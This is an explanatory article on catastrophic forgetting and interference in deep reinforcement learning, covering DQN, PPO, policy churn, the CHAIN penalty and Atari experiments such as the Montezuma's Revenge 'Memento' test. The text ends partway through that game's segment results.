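# Catastrophic forgetting in deep reinforcement learning: how it works, when it appears and how to read a plateau

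## What is catastrophic forgetting, and why are reinforcement learning agents prone to it?

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when learning something new causes a system to lose much of the performance it had already reached. Researchers first described it in the late 1980s, in neural networks that learnt one task and then another. It also affects deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. There it can occur even when the task stays the same, so a program that plays a video game well halfway through its training may later play the same game badly.

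### Agents, rewards and values

In the video game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth across a screen, each using a paddle that moves up and down. The agent is a program that learns to play. The state is the situation at a given moment (in practice, the last few screen images), and an action is a choice such as "up" or "down". The reward is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 the rest of the time. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which either picks one action in each state or assigns each action a probability.

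The agent's goal is a high return, meaning the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a state, or from an action in that state (usually written Q(s, a)). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a point that arrives 35 steps from now adds about 0.70 to the return. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) plotted the action values that their agent had learnt for Pong. While the ball travelled towards the agent's paddle, every action had a value of around 0.7. A moment later, when the paddle had to go up to meet the ball, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because pressing "down" would have lost the point.

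The simplest way to learn such numbers is to keep a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Q-learning, which Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in this tabular form, corrects one entry after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the current estimate and a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the entry for "up" is 0.70, no reward arrives, and the best action in the next state has a value of 0.80. The target is 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, the error is 0.092, and with a learning rate α of 0.1 the entry moves to about 0.709. The target is itself partly an estimate, and training one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping.

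Correcting one entry of a table leaves all the others as they were. (A table can still forget if a second task rewrites the same entries. Graham's agents used tables, and how much they forgot varied widely.)

### Two ways to train a network: DQN and PPO

A table of every possible Pong screen would be far too large, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. The network uses the same weights, which are its adjustable numbers, to turn every screen into values or action probabilities.

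The deep Q-network, or DQN, is the standard example for value functions. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), and the same group's 2015 version gave it its usual form. The network outputs one value for each possible action. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes acts at random to explore. Every step goes into a replay buffer, which held the most recent million frames in the Atari experiments. For each update, the program draws 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the weights to shrink their TD errors. The targets come from the target network, a frozen copy of the first network that the program refreshes at intervals. Mnih and colleagues explain that without the frozen copy, an update that raises the value of one action often raises the values in the next state too, which raises the target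 and pushes the value up further. DQN is off-policy, since much of its data comes from older versions of its policy.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed one such method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between two phases. First the current policy plays for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the game at once, and the program estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better things went than the value function had predicted. Then the program makes several passes over this batch, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push an action's probability more than, say, 20% above or below its old level. Schulman and colleagues tested the method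 on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, though a single task brought the average without clipping below zero.

PPO discards its data after each round and collects more. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it does this because it is on-policy, and old samples would show how to improve a policy it no longer has.

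### The addition experiment of 1989

In the classic demonstration of forgetting, which involved no rewards, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that contain a one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on 17 sums that contain a two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that the share of correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the old sums right. Roger Ratcliff found the same effect soon afterwards in networks of several types and sizes.

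In a 1959 experiment, volunteers who learnt one set of word pairs and then a conflicting set forgot the first set fairly gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's loss catastrophic because it contrasted with this gradual decline. French attributes the loss to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise from examples it has seen to new ones. He adds that some networks that failed every old item could relearn the whole set very quickly, so part of the knowledge had survived even though the test did not detect it. Later work showed that forgetting is not always this shallow.

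### Why a fixed task is no protection

McCloskey and Cohen had to switch tasks by hand, but a reinforcement learning agent can cause a similar switch itself, because its policy determines what data it sees. For example, Mnih and colleagues noted in 2013 that if the best action is to move left, samples from the left-hand side will dominate training. If the best action then becomes "right", samples from the right-hand side will dominate instead. The network then hardly trains on the left half of the game, even though the rules haven't changed. In 2015, they added that even a small update to the values can greatly change the policy, and therefore the data.

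Some tasks also come in stages. In Pong, for example, an agent has to return a serve before it can see a long rally. *Clustering-Based Weight Orthogonalization for Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a single task may require several sub-policies that the agent learns one after another, so the states it meets shift as it improves. Forgetting caused by data shifts that the agent's own policy produces is called endogenous forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes the same process in language models. The prompts come from a fixed set, but the mix of prompts that still teach the model something changes during training, and so do the model's answers to any one prompt.

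Correlated experience and changing targets add to the problem. One frame of Pong looks much like the next, so an agent that learnt from frames in the order they arrived would train for long stretches on nearly identical situations, much as the addition network spent its second phase on twos. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, the correct answers are fixed from the start, but a bootstrapped target changes whenever the network does, so the agent may have to relearn a value that was once accurate.

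The replay buffer and the target network only partly solve these problems. Training on shuffled old experience breaks up the correlations and smooths the shifts in data. But the buffer is finite, and new frames replace the oldest. The 2015 agents trained for 50 million frames, so by the end a buffer of one million held only the last 2% of their experience. Once an agent stops making an early mistake, examples of it gradually disappear from the buffer. PPO has no replay buffer.

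Some forgetting is useful, though. When an agent's policy improves, the values it learned for the old policy become wrong, and it should lose them. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting without reference to scores, as a kind of inconsistency between a learner's predictions before and after an update. In its regression experiments, training was most efficient at a moderate level of forgetting. The paper also points out that a learner can lose relevant knowledge with no immediate drop in performance. Definitions based on performance, including the one at the start of this section, miss such losses until the agent needs the lost knowledge.

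### Learning curves, seeds and checkpoints

Most evidence about forgetting comes from learning curves, which plot performance against the amount of training. Nolle and colleagues trained simulated cars to park. After every 10,000 steps, they ran the current policy for 30 episodes, or complete attempts, and plotted the share that succeeded. They averaged each curve over three or five runs.

Runs of the same experiment differ in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights, the exploratory moves and the draws from the buffer. Averaging over seeds can hide forgetting. If five runs all succeed every time and then one collapses to zero, the average falls to 80%, which looks like a mild dip in all five. The method used to reduce the curve to a single number also matters. Schulman and colleagues compared three algorithms on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER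 won 18 when ranked by average reward over the whole of training, but ACER won 28 and PPO won 19 when ranked by reward over the last 100 episodes.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. It lets a researcher return to a good policy after a collapse, or test earlier and later versions of the agent on the same situations.

### Four things that resemble forgetting

Plasticity loss is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. Lillo and Cheney (2025) distinguish it from forgetting in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, because a network may keep its old abilities and still become steadily worse at acquiring new ones. Under the working test in *AltNet* (2025), a network has lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would a freshly initialised one. An agent can have both problems, but a falling score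 on a task it used to do well points to forgetting, while slow progress on a new task points to plasticity loss.

Value estimates can also diverge, that is, grow without limit. The risk comes from combining bootstrapping, off-policy learning and a function approximator such as a neural network, which *Learning to Play* (2026), following the textbook authors Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, calls the deadly triad. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies bootstrapping as the root cause, because a learner that builds targets from its own estimates can drive them upwards in a loop. Calculating the largest possible return often reveals the problem. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an estimate of 500 must be wrong. With forgetting, the values may all look plausible but be wrong for some states. A run can also recover from implausibly large estimates.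 In the experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), estimates commonly grew exponentially at first and then returned to plausible sizes.

An overfitted policy does well in the situations it trained on and badly in others. It may not have forgotten anything, because it never learned the wider skill. Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with an evolutionary method that found fixed sequences of moves exploiting particular Atari games, and judged that such sequences were unlikely to work under random disturbances. In 2015 they tested their own agents from 30 different random starts to guard against overfitting. Overfitting can also overlap with plasticity loss, since *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) counts a failure to generalise to unseen inputs as one form of plasticity loss.

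The remaining explanation for a drop is noise. If a policy parks successfully 80% of the time, its score over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the same weights can easily score 70% in one evaluation and 90% in another. Running a checkpoint for 500 episodes cuts the error to under 2 points and shows whether a drop is real. Some of the jitter in a learning curve remains even then, because small changes to the weights can send the policy into quite different states, which is how Mnih and colleagues explained their very uneven reward curves. In those cases the policy has changed, and jitter is hard to distinguish from brief forgetting except by the size of the drop and how long it lasts.

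### A plateau is not convergence

A plateau is a stretch of training in which measured performance barely changes. Convergence means that further training with the same procedure would not materially change the policy's performance. A policy can plateau without having converged. One of the parking agents that Nolle and colleagues trained held its success rate on the original parking angle for roughly 750,000 steps after moving on to new angles. It then lost the skill as the old examples left its replay buffer.

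A policy that has converged is not necessarily good. On parallel parking, PPO settled at about 60% success, and neither doubling the training time nor searching for better settings helped, so the researchers had to change the reward. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) saw an agent stall at 6,600 points in Montezuma's Revenge however long it trained, while a separate copy that started from the sticking point reached 14,500. Since the game had thousands of points left, the plateau was a limit on what one network could learn in that way.

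## How does learning about one state overwrite the value of another?

Because a network uses the same weights for every state, updating one state's value also changes the values of others. A short derivation gives the size of this change.

### The inner-product rule

Suppose a network with weights θ gives state A the value V(A) and state B the value V(B). The gradient of V(B), written ∇V(B), is a list with one number per weight: the rate at which V(B) rises as that weight increases. The agent visits B and finds a TD error δ_B, which is positive if the value was too low and negative if it was too high. With a step size α (another name for the learning rate), TD learning changes the weights to

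$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\delta_B\,\nabla V(B)$$

V(A) depends on the same weights. If the step is small, V(A) changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in each weight, summed over all the weights:

$$V'(A) - V(A) \approx \nabla V(A)\cdot(\theta' - \theta)$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives the rule:

$$V'(A) - V(A) \approx \alpha\;\delta_B\;\nabla V(A)\cdot\nabla V(B)$$

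The change in A's value is the step size, times the error at B, times the inner product of the two gradients. The inner product is the sum, over all the weights, of the product of the two gradients' entries for that weight. It is large and positive when the same weight changes raise both values, and negative when changes that raise one value lower the other. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derives the same rule for the action values in deep Q-learning. Theorists call the inner product, taken over all pairs of inputs, the neural tangent kernel.

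A table doesn't have this side effect because each entry is its own weight, so the overlap is zero. But this also means the agent can't learn anything about A from a visit to B.

### A worked example with two states

A value function with two weights is enough to show the overwriting. Each state has two numerical features, (1, 0) for state A and (0.8, 0.6) for state B. A state's value is its first feature times the first weight plus its second feature times the second weight. The gradient of the value with respect to the weights is then the state's features, and the rule is exact.

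The weights start at (1, 0). They give A the value 1, which is correct, and B the value 0.8. But B's target is −1, so its error is −1.8. One step of size 1 changes the weights by −1.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.44, −1.08), to (−0.44, −1.08). B now has the correct value, but A's value has dropped from 1 to −0.44, even though the agent did not visit A. The rule gives the same change in A's value, 1 × (−1.8) × 0.8 = −1.44, where 0.8 is the inner product of the two states' features.

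| Weights | Value of A (correct: 1) | Value of B (correct: −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), before the update | 1 | 0.8 |
| (−0.44, −1.08), after one update on B | −0.44 | −1 |
| (1, −3), a solution for both | 1 | −1 |

The last row shows that the weights (1, −3) fit both states perfectly, so lack of capacity is not the cause. An update on B moves the weights only along the direction (0.8, 0.6), and no step in that direction leads from (1, 0) to (1, −3). A smaller step size only delays the forgetting, because if the agent keeps training on B alone, the small steps add up to the same total change and A's value still ends up at −0.44.

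Alternating between the two states does work, which is why replaying old experience helps. The next update on A brings its value back to 1 and leaves B's at 0.152. The next three updates on B lower A's value to about 0.08, 0.41 and 0.62, with an update on A returning it to 1 after each. Each round removes 36% of the remaining error, so the weights approach (1, −3).

The same overlap can also be useful, because the term in the equation that causes interference also produces generalisation. If both states were worth 1 and the weights started at (0, 0), one update on B would raise the estimated value of A from 0 to 0.8 without any visit to A.

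### How a wrong value spreads

Suppose A's value is the agent's estimate for the best action in some situation, and its estimate for the only alternative is 0.5, which the update on B leaves unchanged. Before the update, the agent prefers the best action, which it values at 1. The update lowers that value to −0.44, so the agent switches to the alternative. It will now rarely take the better action unless it is exploring, so it collects little of the data that would correct the mistake.

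Bootstrapping carries the error to further states. If a state leads to A with no reward on the way and the discount factor is 0.9, its target should be 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A method that learns state values will instead compute 0.9 × (−0.44) = −0.396 and train an accurate estimate towards this wrong target. Q-learning reduces the error here because its target uses the highest action value in the next state. That is the alternative action's 0.5, which gives a target of 0.45, half the correct value. A frozen target network delays the error until the next refresh.

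### The rule in a whole network

With many states and actions, the rule becomes a matrix equation. If Q is the list of all action values, then an average update gives approximately

$$Q' \approx Q + \alpha\,K\,D\,(\mathcal{T}Q - Q)$$

Here 𝒯Q − Q is the list of errors relative to the bootstrapped targets, D holds each state-action pair's share of the training data, and K holds all the gradient inner products. Achiam and colleagues point out that these factors multiply, so they can make each other worse. For example, if some actions are missing from the data, their values change only through generalisation from other actions. A slight upward bias in those values then enters the targets of earlier states, and training on the inflated targets pushes the missing actions' values up again. If the values were stored in a table, those of the missing actions would stay wrong but would not keep growing.

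The same paper gives a condition under which Q-learning with linear features is guaranteed to converge to the correct values if the step size is small enough. The condition compares two quantities for each state-action pair. The first is the sum of the absolute inner products between its gradient and the gradients of all other pairs, each weighted by the other pair's share of the data. The second is the inner product of its gradient with itself, weighted by its own share. The first must be no more than (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times the second, which is 0.5% of it when the discount factor γ is 0.99. In the two-state example, the first is 80% of the second. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that it is far too strict to explain why linear TD learning often works. It shows how close to a table an approximator has to be for this kind of proof to work.

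They also measured the overlaps in freshly initialised networks, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robot tasks. The overlaps, measured relative to each gradient's inner product with itself, grew with the depth of the network and showed no clear relation to its width. They tended to be largest in networks built from ReLUs, a very common type of unit. To test the theory, the researchers then built an algorithm, PreQN, that adjusts the errors in each batch to cancel the overlaps among the examples in it, but not their overlaps with states outside the batch. PreQN learnt five robot tasks without a target network, and did better than standard methods on some of them and worse on others. With ReLU networks it still diverged occasionally.

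For an ordinary network the rule is only approximate, because the gradients change as the weights do. It becomes exact in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where the kernel stays constant throughout training. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) uses that limit to work out how values evolve when both the batches and the TD targets change over time. Even with a constant kernel, the choice and order of the batches strongly affect the values at the end of a fixed period of training, as they do in the two-state example.

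### Interference in TD learning and in supervised learning

Supervised networks share weights too, so why should reinforcement learning suffer more? The answer depends on whether neighbouring states have errors in the same direction. To first order, an update on B changes half the squared error at A by

$$-\alpha\;\delta_A\,\delta_B\;\nabla V(A)\cdot\nabla V(B)$$

When the overlap is positive, correcting B's value also improves A's if both are too low, but makes A's worse if one is too low and the other too high.

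This formula can miss interference with a state whose value is already correct. In the two-state example, δ_A was zero, so the formula predicts no harm to A, yet A's squared error rose from 0 to 2.07. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore defines interference as the actual change in squared TD error after an update, which captures this increase.

In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) compared ordinary image classifiers with reinforcement learning agents that had to classify the same images while seeing only part of them. An agent began with a window of 8 by 8 pixels in the centre of the image. At each step it could move the window to reveal more of the image or name a class, and it had 20 steps to get the answer right. For every network, they measured the average gradient overlap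 and the generalisation gap, which is the difference between performance on training images and on new ones.

Among the classifiers, networks with lower overlap had smaller generalisation gaps, with a correlation above 0.9 across all runs. Among the agents that learnt values by TD, the networks with low overlap generalised worst once they had enough training images. Bengio and colleagues read this reversal as memorisation, in which the network stores its training situations much as a table would. But the trend was weak when they pooled all sizes of training set. Supervised networks that predicted numbers instead of classes also gave mixed results, so part of the contrast may come from the type of output rather than from TD learning.

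Their Atari experiments isolate bootstrapping better because every network predicted the same kind of value. The researchers updated a network on one moment of a game and measured how the TD loss changed at moments up to 30 steps earlier or later. When the targets were fixed, using either actual returns or the estimates of a fully trained network, an update also improved the estimates for nearby moments, especially those within about ten steps. When the network supplied its own targets, this benefit was more than ten times smaller and faded faster. With two of the four optimisers (the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes), the update made nearby estimates slightly worse. The researchers also reduced the reliance on bootstrapping by using TD(λ), which mixes longer stretches of real reward into the target. As the targets depended less on the network's own estimates, the gradients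 of neighbouring moments became more similar.

Bengio and colleagues suspect that inconsistent targets cause the overwriting. Suppose there are no rewards and no discounting, so that each state's target is the value of the next state. If a network predicts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 for successive states, every value is below its target, and an update that raises one value also improves its neighbours. If it predicts 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign, so any update moves half of the values in the wrong direction. In Ms. Pac-Man, DQN agents that combined large overlaps with frequent sign changes scored much worse than the rest. A much smaller learning rate reduced the problem but required many more updates. Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have a complete explanation.

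A target network can increase interference, even though its frozen targets change less often. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that a target network significantly increased interference and lowered performance in a setting that did not need one. In another setting, learning without a target network was fast but unstable, and the target network was the better choice.

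Even if bootstrapping drives networks towards low overlap, they may still forget more than a lookup table would. A small average overlap can hide large effects in opposite directions, and when two actions have nearly equal values, even a tiny change is enough to reverse the agent's preference between them.

### Policy churn

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues counted these reversals in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022). They trained Double DQN, a close relative of DQN, and R2D2, a larger agent with a memory, on 15 Atari games. When they checked states from the replay buffer, a single update had changed the highest-valued action in about 9% of them for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2. A Double DQN update uses only 32 stored steps, so nearly all of the affected states were outside the batch. Over the ten million updates of a full training run, the highest-valued action in an average state changes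 about a million times.

Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, to estimate how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. Their median estimate was 1,000, but the measured number was about one.

The researchers then tested possible causes one at a time:

- *Interchangeable actions.* If the agent were merely switching between buttons that do the same thing, churn would depend on how many such buttons a game has. It was similar across games with very different action sets, and most switches were not between equivalent actions.
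- *Close calls.* Advantage learning, a method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest, reduced churn substantially. Near-ties therefore account for part of it.
- *Shifting data.* After 50 million frames, the researchers froze the policy that generated the data and let a copy of the network keep learning from it. Churn stayed high.
- *Shifting targets.* They also replaced the bootstrapped targets with actual returns, which turned the task into ordinary regression. Churn was still about as high.
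- *Depth.* Freezing every layer except the last made churn drop dramatically. What remained was a linear function of fixed features.

Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn requires a nonlinear network, in which any update can affect every state, and noisy updates. The noise can come from small batches, high learning rates or unreliable targets. Bootstrapping can add to it, but churn doesn't depend on bootstrapping. Interference can also occur in a linear model, as in the two-state example, but in these Atari agents most of the churn came with training the deeper layers.

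Churn also continued late in training, after the score had stopped improving. Each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions, even in Pong, where the policy was arguably optimal. A policy can therefore keep changing while its learning curve is flat.

Most of these changes are probably harmless, because in many states the choice of action hardly matters, such as when the ball in Pong is travelling away from the agent. The researchers checked this in Catch, a toy game small enough for them to calculate the correct values. Well after the agent had mastered the game, its preferred action changed mostly in states where the actions were equally good, and changed less and less often where the choice mattered. After 100 updates, R2D2's policy had usually moved little further from its starting point than after 20, which suggests that the preferred action keeps flipping in the same subset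 of states. Updates therefore constantly change the policy in states outside the batch, but this churn becomes forgetting only when the agent loses a preference that it needs.

This constant change in the policy, called churn, may even help the agent explore. Schaul and colleagues turned off Double DQN's random exploratory actions after the first 2% of training, and in many games it learnt just as well. They argue that the agent still explored because its changing policy led it to try many different courses of action. When they reduced churn by having the agent act with the target network, which changed only every 120,000 frames, performance sometimes dropped. When they removed both the random actions and the churn, performance collapsed in most games.

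That is good evidence that some policy change helps exploration, but not that agents need all of it. An acting network refreshed only once every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit. R2D2 also relied more on random actions, and did worse without them in about half of the games.

### The chain effect

Churn in one update can distort the next. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) distinguishes value churn, a change in the value estimates for states outside the batch, from policy churn, the same kind of change in the policy's output. Their connection is easiest to see in an actor-critic method, which trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate their values. The actor learns by shifting its actions toward those the critic rates more highly.

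The cycle begins with an ordinary update to each network. By the inner-product rule, the critic's update also changes its values for states outside the batch (value churn), and the actor's update changes its actions in those states (policy churn).

Each kind of churn then affects the other network. The actor changes its actions in the direction that raises the critic's values, so a shift in those values may lead it toward worse actions. When the actor's choices shift, the critic evaluates different actions, so its estimate of the policy's value changes even if its own weights stay the same.

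Churn in the actor and the critic also affects the next update. The critic's target depends on the action the actor would choose in the next state and the value the critic gives that action, and both have drifted. Meanwhile, the actor learns from the critic's altered values. The weights therefore move differently than they would have without churn, which causes more churn. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect and argue that its errors can accumulate and amplify one another.

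DQN has no separate actor, so value churn directly changes which action has the highest value. In PPO, churn can change the policy by more than the clipping range. Suppose the range is 20%, and one batch raises the probability of an action in one state to 1.15 times its old level, which is within the range. A later batch, made up of other states, happens to raise it by another 10%. The action is now 1.265 times as likely as before, and clipping didn't prevent this because it applies only to the states in the current batch.

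Experiments directly support the first part of this account. In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, Tang and Berseth found that Double DQN's value churn grew as updates accumulated, and that after up to 20 updates the preferred action had changed in more than 20% of the sampled states. The evidence for amplification is weaker. In two actor-critic methods, TD3 and SAC, churn grew at first and then levelled off, possibly because their target networks limited it. Tang and Berseth derive the feedback mathematically but leave a theory of its long-term behaviour to future work.

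### Does reducing churn help?

Tang and Berseth's remedy, called CHAIN, adds a penalty to the usual training objective. At each update the program draws a second batch of states and measures how far the network's outputs for them have moved since the previous update. For a value network, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{churn}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Q_{\text{now}}(s_i,a_i) - Q_{\text{previous}}(s_i,a_i)\right)^2$$

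where N is the number of examples in the second batch. Ideally the penalty would apply to the change that the coming update is about to make, but that change is not yet known, so the method uses the last one instead. A coefficient sets how much the penalty counts against ordinary learning. The version for policies measures the distance between the old and new action choices, using KL divergence when the policy is random.

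The penalty reduced churn in all the main algorithms tested, and scores often rose as well. Double DQN improved in MinAtar, most clearly in the games Asterix and Seaquest. PPO did better on most of the simulated robot tasks, and the gains were largest with bigger networks, which normally make PPO less reliable. With layers four times wider than usual, the penalty raised PPO's final score, averaged over six seeds, from 3,014 to 4,917 on Ant and from 2,998 to 4,831 on Humanoid.

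The results for actor-critic methods were less consistent. Stabilising the actor often helped, but stabilising the critic made little difference, and doing both brought no clear extra gain. Tang and Berseth also tried offline learning, where the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded experience. There the penalty raised most scores but lowered a few. On one maze task, the score was 26.7 with a penalty on policy churn and 30.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

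Taking smaller steps is a simpler way to try to reduce churn, since the inner-product rule makes the side effect proportional to the step size. Tang and Berseth tested this and concluded that slower learning is no substitute for their method, CHAIN. Their TD3 results support that conclusion, since halving the learning rate cut the score on the Walker2d task from 4,059 to 2,775. But halving it for Double DQN raised the score from 15.1 to 19.3 in Asterix and from 49.2 to 55.8 in Freeway, so ordinary tuning may provide part of the gain that CHAIN achieves with Double DQN.

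These experiments also measure final scores and speed of learning, not whether the agent kept particular skills. A higher score could come from less forgetting, more accurate targets or steadier policy updates.

In a follow-up paper, *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) extend the method to agents that face one task after another. They argue that the gradients of different states become more alike as the tasks go by, so the matrix of their inner products loses rank and the gradients span fewer independent directions. On their account, each update then changes the network's outputs for more states, this extra churn aligns the gradients further, and the network finds it increasingly hard to fit anything new. Their method, C-CHAIN, did better than related methods in most of 24 test environments. The same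 caution applies to these results, because they scored each agent only on the task it was currently learning. The gains show that the agents preserved more plasticity, but not how much they remembered of earlier tasks.

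## Can an agent forget within a single game, and how is that detected?

Researchers studying forgetting in Atari usually treat each game as one task and look for losses when the agent moves to another game. Fedus and colleagues looked for forgetting within single games. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of rooms, and an agent that learns about a later room may damage the values that got it through the earlier ones. Its score could then stall rather than drop, as the agent reaches the new room, learns a little about it, plays the earlier rooms worse as a result and has to recover. Theorists had suggested in 2019 that interference could hold performance on a plateau in this way, but nobody had tested the idea on a large scale.

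### A copied agent in Montezuma's Revenge

The test began with Rainbow, an extension of DQN that combines several later improvements. Because rewards are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers added a bonus reward for exploration. The agent quickly reached about 6,600 points and stayed there, even after 200 million frames.

They then copied its network. The copy began every episode at the position where the original had stalled and trained only on what happened after that. The two networks had separate weights, so training the copy could not damage the original's play up to that position. The researchers call this the Memento experiment, after a film about a man with amnesia who has to decide what to do without knowing how he got where he is.

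The copy reliably got past 6,600 points. The 14,500 points mentioned earlier were its best score over repeated restarts, not a typical result. A second version that started from the same position with fresh random weights also got past 6,600 points quickly.

Fedus and colleagues tested simpler explanations by training the original agent for longer and by training a wider network with the capacity of two agents. They repeated both tests with targets that included one, three or ten steps of real reward, with five seeds each, and no version reliably beat the original. Lack of exploration did not seem to be the obstacle either, because the original agent's replay buffer already held experience from beyond the point where it got stuck. They interpreted this to mean that the agent had found the next part of the game but could not learn from it without getting worse at the part before.

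Copies also made progress in Gravitar and Venture, two other games that are hard to explore. In Private Eye, the copy played more steadily than the original but scored slightly lower. The researchers attributed the lower score to the game's countdown timer.

### The same test across the Atari games

To repeat the experiment on the whole Atari suite, the researchers needed an automatic way to find the sticking point. They took a stored episode from the trained agent and started the copy at the moment the episode first reached its highest score. They did this for DQN and for Rainbow without the exploration bonus.

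| Change to the agent | Median change in score across games |
|---|---|
| Rainbow, copied and launched from one position | +25.0% |
| Rainbow, copied and launched from several positions | +11.9% |
| Rainbow, trained for 400 million frames instead of 200 million | +3.3% |
| Rainbow, with twice the network capacity | +7.4% or none |
| DQN, copied and launched from one position | +17.0% |

The paper gives inconsistent median gains for the larger network, 7.4% in the main text and zero in an appendix caption. Both are far below the copied agent's 25%.

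Copies beat their originals in about three quarters of the games, for both Rainbow and DQN. These included Asterix and Breakout, which have no rooms or story to divide them into stages. The copies needed only 5 million frames to match the median gain that the original Rainbow agents made with 200 million extra frames. When a copy failed to improve, the researchers mostly blamed the launch rule, which sometimes started the copy in a position it could not escape.

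### What else the copy changes

The copy has advantages besides its separate weights, so Fedus and colleagues go too far in concluding that these controls leave interference as the only important factor.

The main explanation other than forgetting is that the copy gets more practice past the sticking point. The original has to play through the early game in every episode before it sees anything new, and some episodes end before it gets there. The copy spends all its time past that point. If the original spent 2% of its frames there, it would collect one million frames of relevant experience in the time the copy collected 50 million. Finding such frames in the original's buffer shows that it reached the new area, but not that it practised there enough. The researchers note a close connection with Go-Explore, a 2019 method for hard games that returns the agent to the edge of what it has explored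 and continues from there. Restarting at the sticking point can therefore help for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

The launch rule may also inflate the gains. A copy starts with the best score of a stored episode, while the original has to earn those points again in each episode and will sometimes fail. If the copy's total includes those points, as it does in Montezuma's Revenge, a copy that learnt nothing new could still beat the original's average.

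Starting from a single position also makes the task narrower. When the researchers launched Rainbow copies from varied positions with the same top score, the median gain fell by about half, to 11.9%, which they attribute to the copy having to generalise more. A larger share of games improved, though, probably because one hopeless position could no longer spoil a whole run.

The controls do weaken two rival explanations, lack of capacity and plasticity loss. Doubling the network helped very little, which is evidence against a lack of capacity. A larger network still uses the same weights for the whole game, though, so this control does not remove interference. If the original had stalled because its network could no longer learn, a copy with the same weights should have stalled too, and fresh weights should have helped a great deal. But Rainbow copies did slightly better with the original's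 weights, and DQN copies did only slightly better with fresh ones, so plasticity loss may have played a small part in DQN.

A cleaner experiment would start every episode at the beginning and hand control to a second network once the agent passed the sticking point. That would separate the weights without changing the starting states. Another useful control would be a single network that starts half of its episodes at the sticking point. If it improved there while getting worse at the early game, that would show forgetting directly. The paper reports neither experiment. The copied agents do show that the same learning method could get past many of the plateaus, and interference is a plausible reason why the originals did not.

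### Training on one part of a game and testing the rest

Better evidence for interference itself comes from an experiment on a single network. Fedus and colleagues divided each game into segments, each containing all the moments with the same score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first five segments correspond to milestones such as picking up the first key and leaving the first room. For each segment, the researchers trained the network on stored experience from that segment and measured how much the TD error changed in every segment.

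The target network stayed frozen during each test, so a rise in error could not come from a moving target. The results form a matrix with one row for each segment the network trained on and one column for each segment it was tested on. The diagonal shows how training on a segment changes the error on that same segment, which should fall. Off the diagonal, a fall in error means that the learning generalised to the other segment, and a rise means that it interfered.

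They chose two games in which the copied agent had made little progress, Pong and Qbert, and two in which it had done well, Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout:

- *Pong.* Training on almost any segment lowered the error in nearly all the others.
- *Qbert.* Learning generally carried over here too, but training on later segments consistently raised the error in the opening one.
- *Montezuma's Revenge.* Training on any of the first five segments raised the error in all four of the others.
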